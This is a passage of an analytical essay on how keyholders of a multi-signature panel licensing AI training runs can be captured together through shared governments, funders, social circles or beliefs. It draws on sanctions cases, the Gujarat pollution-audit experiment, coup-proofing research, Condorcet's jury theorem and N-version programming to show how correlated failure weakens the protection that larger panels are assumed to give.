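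As a remedy, Ethereum's developers plan to introduce a committee in late 2026 whose members each list transactions that the next block must include. One honest member is enough to get a transaction in, so a government would have to capture the whole committee to keep it out. Spiesberger and Hartenstein (2026) calculate in *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* that someone could bribe the entire committee for less than €2 per block, because members face no penalty for leaving a transaction off their lists. They propose making the next builder forfeit its whole reward for such an omission. Either version would suit payments better than dangerous AI training, where letting one member force an approval would defeat the purpose of having nine.

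### The International Criminal Court and Microsoft

Sanctions can also reach someone abroad through a supplier. In February 2025 President Trump sanctioned Karim Khan, the British chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister. Khan then lost his Microsoft email account. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had blocked it because of the sanctions. heise online's *Criminal Court* described the court as virtually paralysed.

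Microsoft disputes part of this. Its president, Brad Smith, told reporters in June that the company had neither ended nor suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. He did not deny that Khan had lost his account. Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC* reports Microsoft's position that it stayed in contact with the court while "disconnecting" Khan, so that everyone else's services kept running. Microsoft told Satariano and Smialek (2025) of the New York Times that it had consulted the court about the suspension. It later apologized to a parliamentary committee for an inaccuracy in its evidence and maintained that the court itself made the decisions about user access, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*.

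Reports differ over who made the decision, but they agree that a sanctioned official lost his account. If Khan had been a keyholder who needed that account to sign, the panel would have lost his signature whoever made the decision. He was neither American nor in the United States, and a table listing him under Britain or the Netherlands would not have shown the American connection.

Smith has also promised that Microsoft would go to court to fight any government order to halt its cloud operations in Europe, Fortune reported. That would help if a government tried to shut down a whole service, but it would help a single sanctioned customer much less, because American companies must stop serving that customer even without an order to halt operations.

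The dispute grew in September 2026, when the court decided to give up all IT systems from companies under US jurisdiction, according to CNews' *Больше никакой Америки* (2026). Buying from European companies did not solve the problem. CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026) reported that ProcoliX, a Dutch cloud and email supplier, dropped the court for fear of US sanctions. The threat of sanctions can deter a supplier even if US law does not bind it directly.

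*US sanctions against the ICC* (Anderson, 2026) describes how the United States imposed full sanctions on the International Criminal Court on 9 October, with a six-month ultimatum. The same day, the Treasury issued a licence with no set end date that lets American IT firms keep supplying the court, according to *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (Sputnik, 2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of a Dutch newspaper report. If the report is right, the court's software still works, but only as long as the US government allows it. A keyholder who depended on such a licence could still sign, but would have a strong reason not to antagonise the government that issued it.

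### When a shared government is a danger

A keyholder can obey the law and still do their job. Suppose a developer wants to start a training run that could help people make biological weapons, and the US government forbids A to E to approve it. The government has used its power over five keyholders at once, but the panel has still served its purpose. The Tornado Cash sanctions also had a lawful aim, although an appeals court later overturned them.

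Shared nationality also matters little if the threat is a company or a criminal gang, and a shared police force may even protect all five Americans. But if the threat is their own government, it could capture all five together, for example to get approval for a secret military model that the panel was meant to prevent.

In that case the government needs five signatures, and the sanctions cases are weak evidence that it could get them, because they are almost entirely about refusals. A government can obtain refusals just by making signing risky, and one published list can do that for thousands of people it has never identified. To obtain approvals, it must find each keyholder and make her sign. She could resign, destroy her key or go to the newspapers, and a single holdout among A to E would leave the government one signature short. My best reading of the record is that a state can collect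 refusals from private firms within weeks, but nobody has shown that it can do the same with signatures.

Taking keys from a custody service avoids the problem of holdouts because the keyholders don't have to do anything. If service X were American, the US government could reach G and I through it, in addition to A to E, for a total of seven of the nine keyholders.

Forced refusals can also be dangerous. If AI chips stop working unless the panel renews their licences, a government could shut down a foreign rival's chips by forbidding the five keyholders in its own country to sign. The Tornado Cash evidence applies directly to such a scheme and is a reason for caution about making renewal depend on five people in one country.

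Replacing one American, say C, with someone in Japan is not enough if X is an American company. The four remaining Americans are too few to authorize or block anything, but the government can still reach six keys: those of A, B, D and E, and those of G and I through X. The panel would also have to move G and I to a service outside American reach and check that the new member in Japan has no American passport. A useful register would therefore list every government with power over each key instead of one country per person, much as browser makers have proposed for certificate logs.

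## Keyholders who share a funder, a social circle or an ideology

A keyholder can refuse an order, leak it or challenge it in court, but money, friendship and conviction can influence her without one. On the example panel, one foundation funds D, E, G and H. If all four worried about their next grant and guessed what the foundation wanted, they might sign without anyone telling them to. A capturer would then need only one more key to authorize or block a training run.

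### When polluters chose their own auditors

The best evidence on funding comes from pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who visits three times and measures their air and water pollution. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement.

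Under the existing system, the regulator could strike off dishonest auditors, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under a new system for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 continued as before. Under the new system, a lottery assigned each plant its auditor, and a central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits. In the second year, the fee also depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, and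 the most accurate half received 52,500.

Late in the second year, the colleges checked plants in both groups. Auditors under the old system had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for boiler particles, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Most of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant complied. The new system lowered that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

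About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower among plants in the new system than among those in the old (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The fall came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system make the estimate larger. Capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14, although the researchers think those readings were genuine.

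Gujarat's regulator made random assignment of auditors a requirement in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

### What a funder can get without asking

The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. The most relevant comparison for keyholders is within audit firms. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems at once, and reports from the same firm were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new system. Because the comparison is within firms, the difference came from the terms on which they worked rather than from better firms joining the new system.

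The evidence about the separate parts is weaker. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, and audit firms that had recently faced a check reported more accurately even at plants in the old system. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Higher pay without checks leaves room for bribes, and checks without random assignment leave auditors with a reason to be lenient so that plants will hire them again. The experiment therefore does not show that paying keyholders from an independent fund is enough to make their decisions honest.

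Keyholders are also harder to check than auditors. A college can repeat an auditor's pollution reading, but nobody can measure whether a training run the panel refused would have been safe. A second team could review a random sample of the panel's decisions, but it would sometimes disagree with decisions that were still reasonable.

The plants in Gujarat paid for reports about themselves. The closest equivalent would be an AI developer paying the keyholders who license its training runs, and outside evaluators of AI companies face the same conflict. The foundation in the example panel has a weaker conflict of interest because it is not asking for a licence. But it may have strong views about which runs should go ahead, and it funds four keyholders.

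A foundation's influence over the keyholders it funds would depend heavily on the terms of its grants. A keyholder whose grant comes up for renewal every year is in much the same position as an auditor who hopes for more work from the plant he audits. If the foundation paid for her whole term in advance and could not take the money back, it would have less hold over her, at least until she needed her next job.

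Paying keyholders from a central pool could make correlated capture worse. In Gujarat, one pool replaced many separate payers, but its managers had little power over any auditor because a formula set the fees and a lottery assigned the work. If one pool paid all nine keyholders and its manager could cut their salaries at will, the manager would have power over the entire panel.

A funder can also influence a panel by choosing people who already agree with it. The same problem arises with expert witnesses, who tend to favour the side that hired them. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* notes that studies of real cases cannot show whether this is because lawyers pick sympathetic experts or because being hired makes experts sympathetic. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* describes how being hired could bias even an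 honest expert, who begins to feel part of a team and gives more weight to evidence that helps it.

Guaranteed funding should make D, E, G and H more independent if the grants are influencing them. But if the foundation picked them for their opinions, they will probably go on agreeing after the money stops.

### Why rulers recruit guards from one group

Some rulers choose guards who share their identity, because they want people whose fate is tied to their own. In *Coup-Proofing*, Quinlivan (1999) studied how the governments of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria protected themselves from their own armies. Arab states had seen 55 attempted coups between 1949 and 1980, about half of which succeeded. All three governments gave the posts most useful for a coup to members of the ruler's family, tribe or sect, which Quinlivan calls a "community of trust". Such a group could be very small, as in Iraq,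 where Saddam Hussein's tribe made up about 0.1% of the population.

Rulers recruit guards from favoured groups partly because a person's background is easier to see than his loyalty. The University of St Andrews' *Ethnic stacking keeps dictators in power*, which summarizes research on 70 years of African data, calls ethnicity a "shortcut for loyalty". Morency-Laflamme, who compared Benin and Togo, argues that such recruitment also gives a core of soldiers a strong stake in the regime. They may defend the ruler without an order because they expect to lose their positions if he falls.

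A government could appoint keyholders in the same way, for example by choosing nine loyal members of the ruling party. It might then get its signatures without forcing anyone. This could happen even if the keyholders had different employers. An essay in Jadaliyya describes how the network of the Turkish preacher Fethullah Gülen infiltrated the army, police and judiciary. A soldier, a police officer and a judge from that network would have seemed independent if judged only by their employers.

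Even so, rulers do not rely on shared identity alone. The governments that Quinlivan studied also built parallel armies and had several security agencies watch one another.

Research is mixed on how military recruitment from favoured groups affects the risk of a coup. In *Foreign Legionnaires and Military Mutinies*, Escribà-Folch, Faulkner and Mehrl (2025) say it is well established that the make-up of the armed forces influences that risk. But *Unpacking “Stacking”*, a review of this research, notes that scholars have linked such recruitment to both the presence and the absence of coups. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which used data on the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, found that coups became rarer but that the underlying risk to rulers remained high.

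In *The Ethnic Politics of Coup Avoidance*, Lindemann (2011) compares Zambia, which had avoided coups, with Uganda, which had not. He argues that coups are least likely when the government and the army favour the same ethnic groups, or when both are balanced. If he is right, an army's shared identity is most dangerous to a government that does not share it. Likewise, the similarity of a panel's keyholders matters less than how their common loyalty relates to the action they are guarding against.

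### Loyalty that changes direction

Among ordinary soldiers in the American Civil War, too, the effect of a shared background depended on circumstances. Costa and Kahn (2001), in *Cowards and Heroes*, found that Union soldiers were more loyal to their companies when the men were similar in ethnicity, occupation and age. The *Los Angeles Times* article "UCLA researchers study social forces shaping human behavior during war" contrasts two companies from their research. One, full of neighbours and relatives from Worcester County, Massachusetts, saw heavy fighting but had no desertions. In a more mixed company from New York, 16% deserted.

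Among Confederate soldiers, the same kind of bond eventually had the opposite effect. Bearman studied soldiers from North Carolina in *Desertion as localism* (1991). According to *I’m dusting* (2015), a blog post about desertion, he found that men in units whose members had similar backgrounds deserted less than others at the start of the war but more by the end. By then the fighting seemed futile, families were suffering, and many soldiers' homes lay behind Union lines. Loyalty to neighbours may have kept the men in the army at first and later drawn them home.

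A close-knit group of keyholders might turn down improper requests for years, then approve one together when an emergency made approval seem like the loyal choice. A record of good decisions is therefore reassuring mainly about the kinds of pressure the group has already faced.

Social pressure can also work without a leader or a legal threat. *Shame and Ostracism* tracked Union deserters after the Civil War, when they no longer faced punishment. They were more likely to leave their home state, and moved farther away, than men who had never deserted or who had deserted but returned to fight. The effect was stronger for deserters from communities that had supported the war, which fits the idea that they were avoiding their neighbours' contempt.

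A keyholder might face a similar loss if her friends, spouse and likely future employers all belonged to one political movement. She and every other keyholder from the same circle would know how those people would react to their decisions. Social ties among company directors raise the same concern.

### The assassination of Indira Gandhi

In June 1984 the Indian army entered the Golden Temple in Amritsar, Sikhism's holiest shrine, to remove armed militants. The operation, called Blue Star, led to deaths, damaged part of the complex and greatly offended some Sikhs, according to the Supreme Court of India's *Kehar Singh v. State* (1988). On 31 October, Sub-Inspector Beant Singh and Constable Satwant Singh, two Sikh police officers who guarded Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, shot her dead in the grounds of her home.

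The guards wanted revenge for the attack on the temple, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *India high court frees Sikh in Gandhi case*. The attack was thus a common cause that gave two trusted guards the same reason to turn on the person they protected, without any bribe or threat.

The shared grievance supplied a motive, but a few people also planned the killing together. Beant Singh died shortly after the shooting. In 1986 a trial court convicted Satwant Singh of the murder and two other men of conspiring with him, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *3 Sikhs Sentenced to Death for Indira Gandhi Slaying*. The two were Kehar Singh, a government employee, and Balbir Singh, also a Sikh sub-inspector on Gandhi's security staff. An official inquiry likewise concluded that several people had taken part, but it found no foreign involvement, according to EBSCO's *Satwant Singh*.

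In 1988 the Supreme Court upheld Kehar Singh's conviction but acquitted Balbir Singh, whom a court had wrongly sentenced to death. Balbir Singh shared the killers' religion and workplace. A common background may be a reason to ask about a shared vulnerability, but it is poor evidence about any individual. Excluding everyone of one religion from a panel would rule out many reliable people, and the remaining members could still share a grievance for some other reason.

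The case also differs from a panel because a single armed guard can kill, while two keyholders with the same grievance would still be three signatures short under a 5-of-9 rule. The assassination shows that one event can turn two guards, but not how often an event would turn five.

Famous cases cannot provide that estimate. We know about the guards who killed a prime minister, but nobody has counted the guards who felt a similar anger and did nothing. The research on armies makes broader comparisons, but soldiers work under commanders and may die if they choose wrongly, while most keyholders would decide at a desk. None of these studies measured how people with signing keys behave.

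### Telling agreement from capture

Independent keyholders can also agree because the evidence is sound, so a voting bloc is a reason to look for a shared weakness but not proof of one. Some shared values make a panel stronger. Suppose that A to E, the five Americans, would all refuse an unlawful order from their own government. Only four keyholders might then approve the run, one too few. Replacing two of the five with people who might obey would make the panel more varied but less safe.

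Keyholders who share a belief also share a vulnerability if one argument, one leader or one threat to their cause would move them all towards the action that the panel is meant to prevent. This applies even if the belief is true and they hold it sincerely.

For example, suppose the foundation chose D, E, G and H because they believe that a rival country must never lead in AI. A capturer could forge intelligence that the rival was weeks from a breakthrough, and all four might approve a reckless training run to stay ahead. The capturer would not have to contact any of them, and each would think she had decided independently. If they instead shared the belief that no run should start without outside safety tests, the same forgery would have much less effect.

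The answer can differ for authorizing and blocking, so each needs its own test. The table applies it to four invented examples.

| What the keyholders share | What could move them together | Effect on a forbidden run | Effect on a legitimate run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A commitment to refuse unlawful orders | A false but convincing legal opinion | They refuse, unless the opinion calls it lawful | They may block it if the opinion calls it unlawful |
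| A belief that a rival country must not lead in AI | Forged intelligence about the rival | They may approve it | Little |
| A belief that all very large runs are too dangerous | Any application for such a run | They refuse | They block it |
| Trust in one respected scientist | Her advice, or pressure on her | They follow her | They follow her |

Nobody can be certain how independent a candidate is, but some evidence helps. Whoever appoints the panel could ask candidates what evidence would persuade them to approve an emergency run, then consider who could fake it. They could also look for times when a candidate opposed her own side even though it harmed her own interests. Public disagreement with a movement's leader is better evidence of independence than a promise of it, though it may not predict how she would respond to a threat against the whole movement.

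The test also has to cover the keyholders who take no money from the foundation. If C shared the four grantees' fear of the rival country, the forged intelligence could persuade all five to sign, but the panel's table would still list C's funder as separate.

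## Why adding correlated keyholders gives little extra protection

Adding keyholders to a panel can give little extra protection if the new members have the same weaknesses as the old ones. A panel of 29 can then be almost as easy to capture as a panel of nine. Adding members works well if each one has to be captured separately, because a capturer then has to bribe, deceive or threaten more people.

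### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the classic argument for large groups in 1785. It concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. On a licensing panel, a correct vote would approve a safe training run or refuse a dangerous one.

Condorcet assumed that all voters have the same chance of being right, and that this chance is above one half. He also assumed they are independent, so knowing whether one voter was right gives no clue about the others. Under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely to decide correctly, and the probability approaches 100% as the group grows (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jury Theorems*, 2021).

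Nine independent voters who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 73% of the time. If the nine always vote alike, the majority is right only 60% of the time, the same as a single voter.

Taken literally, the theorem implies that large groups are almost infallible. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) calculate that if 100,000 independent voters were each right 51% of the time, the majority would be right with a probability of about 0.99999999987. They reject this conclusion and attribute it to the assumption that voters are independent, which can fail even if the voters never speak to one another.

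In one example, a government asks a group of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and prevents them from communicating. If the published figures make banks look healthier than they are, most of the economists will make the same mistake. They may also rely on the same faulty theory, or the weather may give them all headaches that impair their judgment. Similarly, if nine keyholders read the same misleading safety report from a developer, most of them would make the same mistake, even if they read it in separate rooms.

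### What survives when votes are correlated

Large groups can still be reliable if the correlation is weak enough. According to *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017), Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that Condorcet's conclusion about very large groups holds if the average covariance between voters is small enough. Covariance measures how far two voters tend to be right or wrong together. Pivato extends this result to many other voting rules and to choices among more than two options, provided that the average covariance becomes small as the group grows.

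New members can meet this condition if they bring new backgrounds. Suppose keyholders from the same country always act alike, but those from different countries act independently. Fifty keyholders from one country are then equivalent to one keyholder, while fifty split evenly among ten countries are equivalent to ten independent ones. Adding keyholders from new countries keeps lowering the average covariance, but adding more from the same countries does not.

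The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Peleg and Zamir (2008), in *Condorcet Jury Theorem*, describe a large family of cases in which the average covariance stays above zero and the majority still becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. For instance, suppose voters are each right 90% of the time when the shared evidence is clear and 60% when it is murky. Their votes stay correlated however many voters there are, but the majority of a large group will almost certainly be right in both situations.

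Votes become independent again when the shared evidence is held fixed, but that evidence is sometimes misleading, and then the typical voter is wrong more often than right. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry calls this a "fundamental tension" between independence and competence. Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem therefore assumes only that voters do well more often than they do equally badly. Under that assumption, larger groups are still more reliable than small ones, but their reliability levels off below 100%.

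Suppose the evidence is helpful three quarters of the time and misleading otherwise. Each voter is right 70% of the time when the evidence is helpful and 30% when it is misleading, which is 60% overall. Nine such voters produce a correct majority 70% of the time, compared with 73% if they were independent. More voters would help a little, but the majority could never be right more than 75% of the time, because a large group is nearly always wrong when the evidence is misleading. A better source of evidence would raise that limit.

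An influential colleague can have a similar effect. Dietrich and Spiekermann's chapter *Jury Theorems* describes a model in which each voter sometimes copies an opinion leader. If the voters are right 60% of the time on their own, a huge group stops being infallible once each member copies the leader about one time in six, because the copied votes cancel the group's small advantage whenever the leader is wrong.

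Correlation can sometimes make a group more likely to succeed. Suppose nine voters who are each right 60% of the time must all vote correctly for the group to succeed. Independent voters will do this 1% of the time, but voters who always agree will do it 60% of the time. Pivato notes that Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2011) found a voting rule that cancels the effect of correlation in one class of models. Correlation hurts if success takes fewer correct votes than that rule requires, and helps if it takes more.

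The same arithmetic applies to capture. The table assumes that each of nine keyholders has a 10% chance of being captured, meaning that her key is used as the capturer wants.

| Keyholders the capturer needs | Chance if they fall independently | Chance if they always fall together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 10% |
| 2 | 23% | 10% |
| 3 | 5.3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.089% | 10% |
| 9 | 0.0000001% | 10% |

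Correlation helps a capturer who needs three or more of these keyholders and hinders one who needs only one or two. Under a 9-of-9 rule, it therefore makes a capturer much more likely to be able to authorize a forbidden run but less likely to be able to block a legitimate one. Under the example panel's 5-of-9 rule, it makes a capturer more likely to be able to authorize a forbidden run and more likely to be able to block a legitimate one.

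### The effective number of keyholders

A formula converts a number of correlated keyholders into the equivalent number of independent ones. Suppose each of n keyholders estimates how dangerous a training run is, and the panel averages the estimates. Each person's error has variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical.

The variance of the average error has two parts, one from the n individual errors and one from the n(n − 1) ordered pairs:

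(nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²) / n² = σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

If m keyholders were fully independent, the variance of their average error would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it.

| Actual keyholders | Effective number at ρ = 0.1 | At ρ = 0.3 | At ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5.00 | 2.65 | 1.80 |
| 29 | 7.63 | 3.09 | 1.93 |
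| 100 | 9.17 | 3.26 | 1.98 |
| No limit | 10.00 | 3.33 | 2.00 |

At a correlation of 0.3, expanding a panel from nine members to a hundred would add the equivalent of about 0.6 of an independent keyholder. Reducing the correlation to 0.1 would help far more, because the original nine would then be equivalent to five independent keyholders. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) studies this general problem and describes the upper bounds as "remarkably low".

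Recent measurements come from panels of AI models that judge text. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.18 independent judges. Five judges would already have counted as 1.96.

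Other panels of AI judges show a similar loss. *SynthAVE* (2026) estimates that 21 judges, some of them the same model with different instructions, were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.5. Three leading models from different companies had an error correlation of 0.56 and were equivalent to 1.4. These figures describe AI models on particular tasks, and human keyholders could be more correlated or less.

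A higher effective number does not guarantee better decisions. Hossain and colleagues also tested a mixed panel of 11 stronger and weaker models, which counted as 3.8 independent judges. The panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of questions in one test, but the three leading models scored 93.3% because each was more accurate. The formula describes the precision of an average, so a different calculation is needed for a panel that can be captured once a threshold number of its members are compromised.

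### The chance of losing five keys

Suppose again that each of the nine keyholders has a 10% chance of being captured. If their captures are independent, the chance that five or more are captured is 0.089%, or about 1 in 1,100.

Now suppose that a common cause captures all nine keyholders 2% of the time. For each keyholder's total risk to stay at 10%, the risk of being captured separately in the other 98% of cases must be about 8.2%. Five or more keyholders are then captured in 0.034% of those cases. The total risk of losing the panel is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00034, or about 2.0%, which is 23 times the risk if the keyholders were independent. Examining the keyholders one by one would not reveal this increase, because each still has a 10% risk.

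Enlarging the panel makes the gap much wider:

| Rule | Chance of losing a majority if independent | With a 2% common cause | How many times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-of-9 | 0.089% | 2.03% | 23 |
| 8-of-15 | 0.0034% | 2.00% | About 600 |
| 15-of-29 | 0.000002% | 2.00% | About 1 million |

With 29 independent keyholders, the chance of losing 15 is about 2 in 100 million. With the common cause, the chance is barely different from the nine-member figure, because an event that captures everyone also captures the 20 new members. A higher threshold would not help either. Even if all 29 had to sign, the capturer would still succeed 2% of the time.

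A common cause can greatly raise the risk even if it captures fewer keyholders than the threshold. Suppose that pressure from the foundation captures D, E, G and H together 2% of the time, and that each of the nine keyholders still has a total capture risk of 10%. When those four are captured, the capturer needs only one of the other five and has a 41% chance of getting at least one. The overall risk of losing at least five keys is 0.88%, about ten times what it would be if all nine keyholders were independent.

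The 2% figure is invented, and a real panel would have trouble estimating its own. But the comparison does not depend much on the exact value. If the common cause occurred only 0.2% of the time, it would still account for most of the risk to the nine-member panel and nearly all the risk to the larger ones.

Average correlation can hide the risk that one event captures every keyholder at once. Consider two panels of 29, each with a 15-of-29 rule. On the first, a common cause captures everyone 2% of the time. On the second, a tense political climate, present about 38% of the time, raises each keyholder's separate risk to about 27%, and nobody is captured when the climate is calm. On both panels, each keyholder's total risk is 10%, the correlation between any two is about 0.18, and the effective number of independent keyholders is 4.7. But the chance of losing 15 keys is 2.0% on the first panel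 and only 0.13% on the second, because even in a tense climate 15 keyholders must be captured separately.

Hossain and colleagues found that when errors in their AI panels were concentrated in a smaller group of judges, the measured correlation could fall even as the majority became less reliable. The average correlation across a whole panel is therefore a poor substitute for knowing which members could fail together.

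### Programmers who made the same mistakes

People can fail together even if they work separately and have no common employer. Software engineers learned this from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and a computer takes the majority result. The method relies on the teams making different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students could use any reference book but could not discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers accepted it.

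Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of an extensively tested program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the same cases, and eight failed together on two of them. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, there would have been only about 126 cases with more than one failure.

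About half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact mathematics but not with a computer's limited precision. Others, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. The common faults appeared in programs from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of them.

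Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead many people to make the same mistakes. If so, a difficult passage in a safety report could mislead nine keyholders in the same way, even if they had nothing else in common. Appointing people from different organizations would not make the passage less difficult, though a specialist who knew the likely mistakes might catch them.

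The experiment was limited because the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that voting among programs may be less reliable than it would be if the programs failed independently, not that it is useless. Supporters of the method criticized the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused some of them of misdescribing it. The method is attracting new interest because AI has made extra versions of a program cheap to write, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). But AI models make correlated errors, so these versions may also share mistakes.

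Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when failures must be extremely rare. To check the claimed risk of 2 in 100 million for 29 independent keyholders, a licensing panel would need to make tens of millions of decisions, and it might make only a few a year. The figure therefore follows from assuming independence, and no panel could confirm it from experience.

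### When unanimity is a warning

A long run of agreement among witnesses can weaken their evidence if they might share a source of error. *Too good to be true* (Gunn and colleagues, 2016) shows this with identity parades, in which witnesses try to pick a criminal out of a line of people. There is a small chance that the police have set up the line badly, for example by including volunteers who do not match the description. If so, witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not he is guilty.

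Suppose, for example, that the suspect in an identity parade is as likely to be guilty as innocent. In a fair parade, a witness picks a guilty suspect 50% of the time and an innocent one 10% of the time. There is a 1% chance that the parade is unfair.

| Witnesses who all pick the suspect | Probability that he is guilty |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82% |
| 3 | 94% |
| 5 | 86% |
| 10 | 56% |

The first few identifications make guilt more likely. But ten witnesses in a row would rarely pick even a guilty man at a fair identity parade, so ten identifications mostly suggest that the parade was unfair, in which case they aren't evidence for or against his guilt.

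The same reasoning applies to a panel's approvals. Suppose a capturer controls all nine keys 2% of the time, and the panel is considering a controversial run that each independent keyholder would approve with 70% probability. Nine independent keyholders would all approve only 4% of the time, so if all nine approve, the probability of capture rises from 2% to 34%. For a plainly safe run that each keyholder would approve 99% of the time, unanimous approval leaves the probability of capture at about 2%.

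Unanimity is therefore more worrying when honest keyholders would probably disagree. Before anyone votes, a panel could ask members to record how controversial they expect the decision to be, then investigate if an application they expected to be controversial passes without dissent. Dissent is only weak reassurance, however, because someone who controls nine keys and needs five could tell the other four keyholders to vote no.

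Kohli's AI judges show how much shared errors can reduce the value of agreement. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors had been independent. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected with independent errors.

### Guards who rely on one another

Extra keyholders can also change how the existing ones behave. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear plants. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that more guards could make the plants less secure. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) lists his three reasons: common-mode error, in which one fault defeats several safeguards; social shirking, in which people make less effort because others are also responsible;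 and overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected.

On a licensing panel, a keyholder might skim a 300-page safety report because eight colleagues are reading it too. The developer might propose a riskier run because it trusts the panel to catch any problem. If shirking doubled each keyholder's chance of missing a deception from 10% to 20%, the chance that five or more of the nine would miss it would rise from 0.089% to 2.0%, even if their mistakes were otherwise independent. That increase is nearly the same as the one the common cause produced.

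More keyholders could still be worthwhile. If 29 keyholders each had a 20% chance of missing the deception, at least 15 would miss it only 0.014% of the time, so they would do better than nine alert keyholders. The larger panel would keep its advantage until each member's risk reached nearly 24%. This calculation leaves out any common cause of failure, and adding members would not remove one.

The evidence on guards is similarly mixed. Ghaffarzadegan's computer simulation of a simple security system supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including common-mode error. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, adds further ways hiring more guards could backfire, such as weakening guards' belief that they are valued members of a team. He cites interviews and other information suggesting that these further effects had occurred at some American nuclear plants. But he points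 out that Sagan's argument shows only that the number of guards needs careful thought, not that adding guards brings no substantial benefit.

A panel can reduce shirking by giving each keyholder something only she checks, or by asking members for written reasons before they see one another's votes. A member who must explain why she believes a test result cannot easily leave the checking to the others. Both methods take time, and assigning separate tasks could leave only one person able to notice a given problem.

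### A capturer does not choose at random

All these calculations treat failure as a matter of chance. Jurors misread evidence and programmers forget special cases, but no opponent is studying them to find the mistake that most of them would make. Someone trying to capture the keyholders can look for a weakness they share and ignore the weaknesses they don't.

Suppose someone tries to bribe all nine members of the example panel and has an independent 10% chance of success with each. His chance of getting five or more keys is only 0.089%. If custody service X is no harder to bribe than a single member, he can approach X instead and have a 10% chance of getting six keys. That makes him more than a hundred times as likely to succeed against the same keyholders.

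The panel's voting record would not reveal this. A, B, D, E, G and I might have disagreed about every application for years, so that their measured correlation was close to zero and their effective number close to six, yet X could still sign for all of them tomorrow. Past votes reveal shared opinions and habits of reasoning, but they provide little evidence about a supplier, a law or a threat that nobody has yet used.

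A determined capturer can also deliberately cause failures that would rarely happen by accident. If X accidentally exposed its customers' keys once in a thousand years, the panel might reasonably accept the risk. But that low accident rate would not protect the panel if someone could bribe one administrator to expose the keys next week. Counting how many separate targets a capturer must capture, as the Nakamoto coefficient does, is therefore more useful than estimating how often the keyholders would fail by chance.

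Knight and Leveson noted that hardware designers look for faults that could disable several parts at once and change the design to remove those faults, rather than relying on chance to make their backup systems different. A panel's designers could do the same before adding members, starting by asking what each keyholder depends on and who else depends on it.

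## Criteria for judging whether a keyholder is independent

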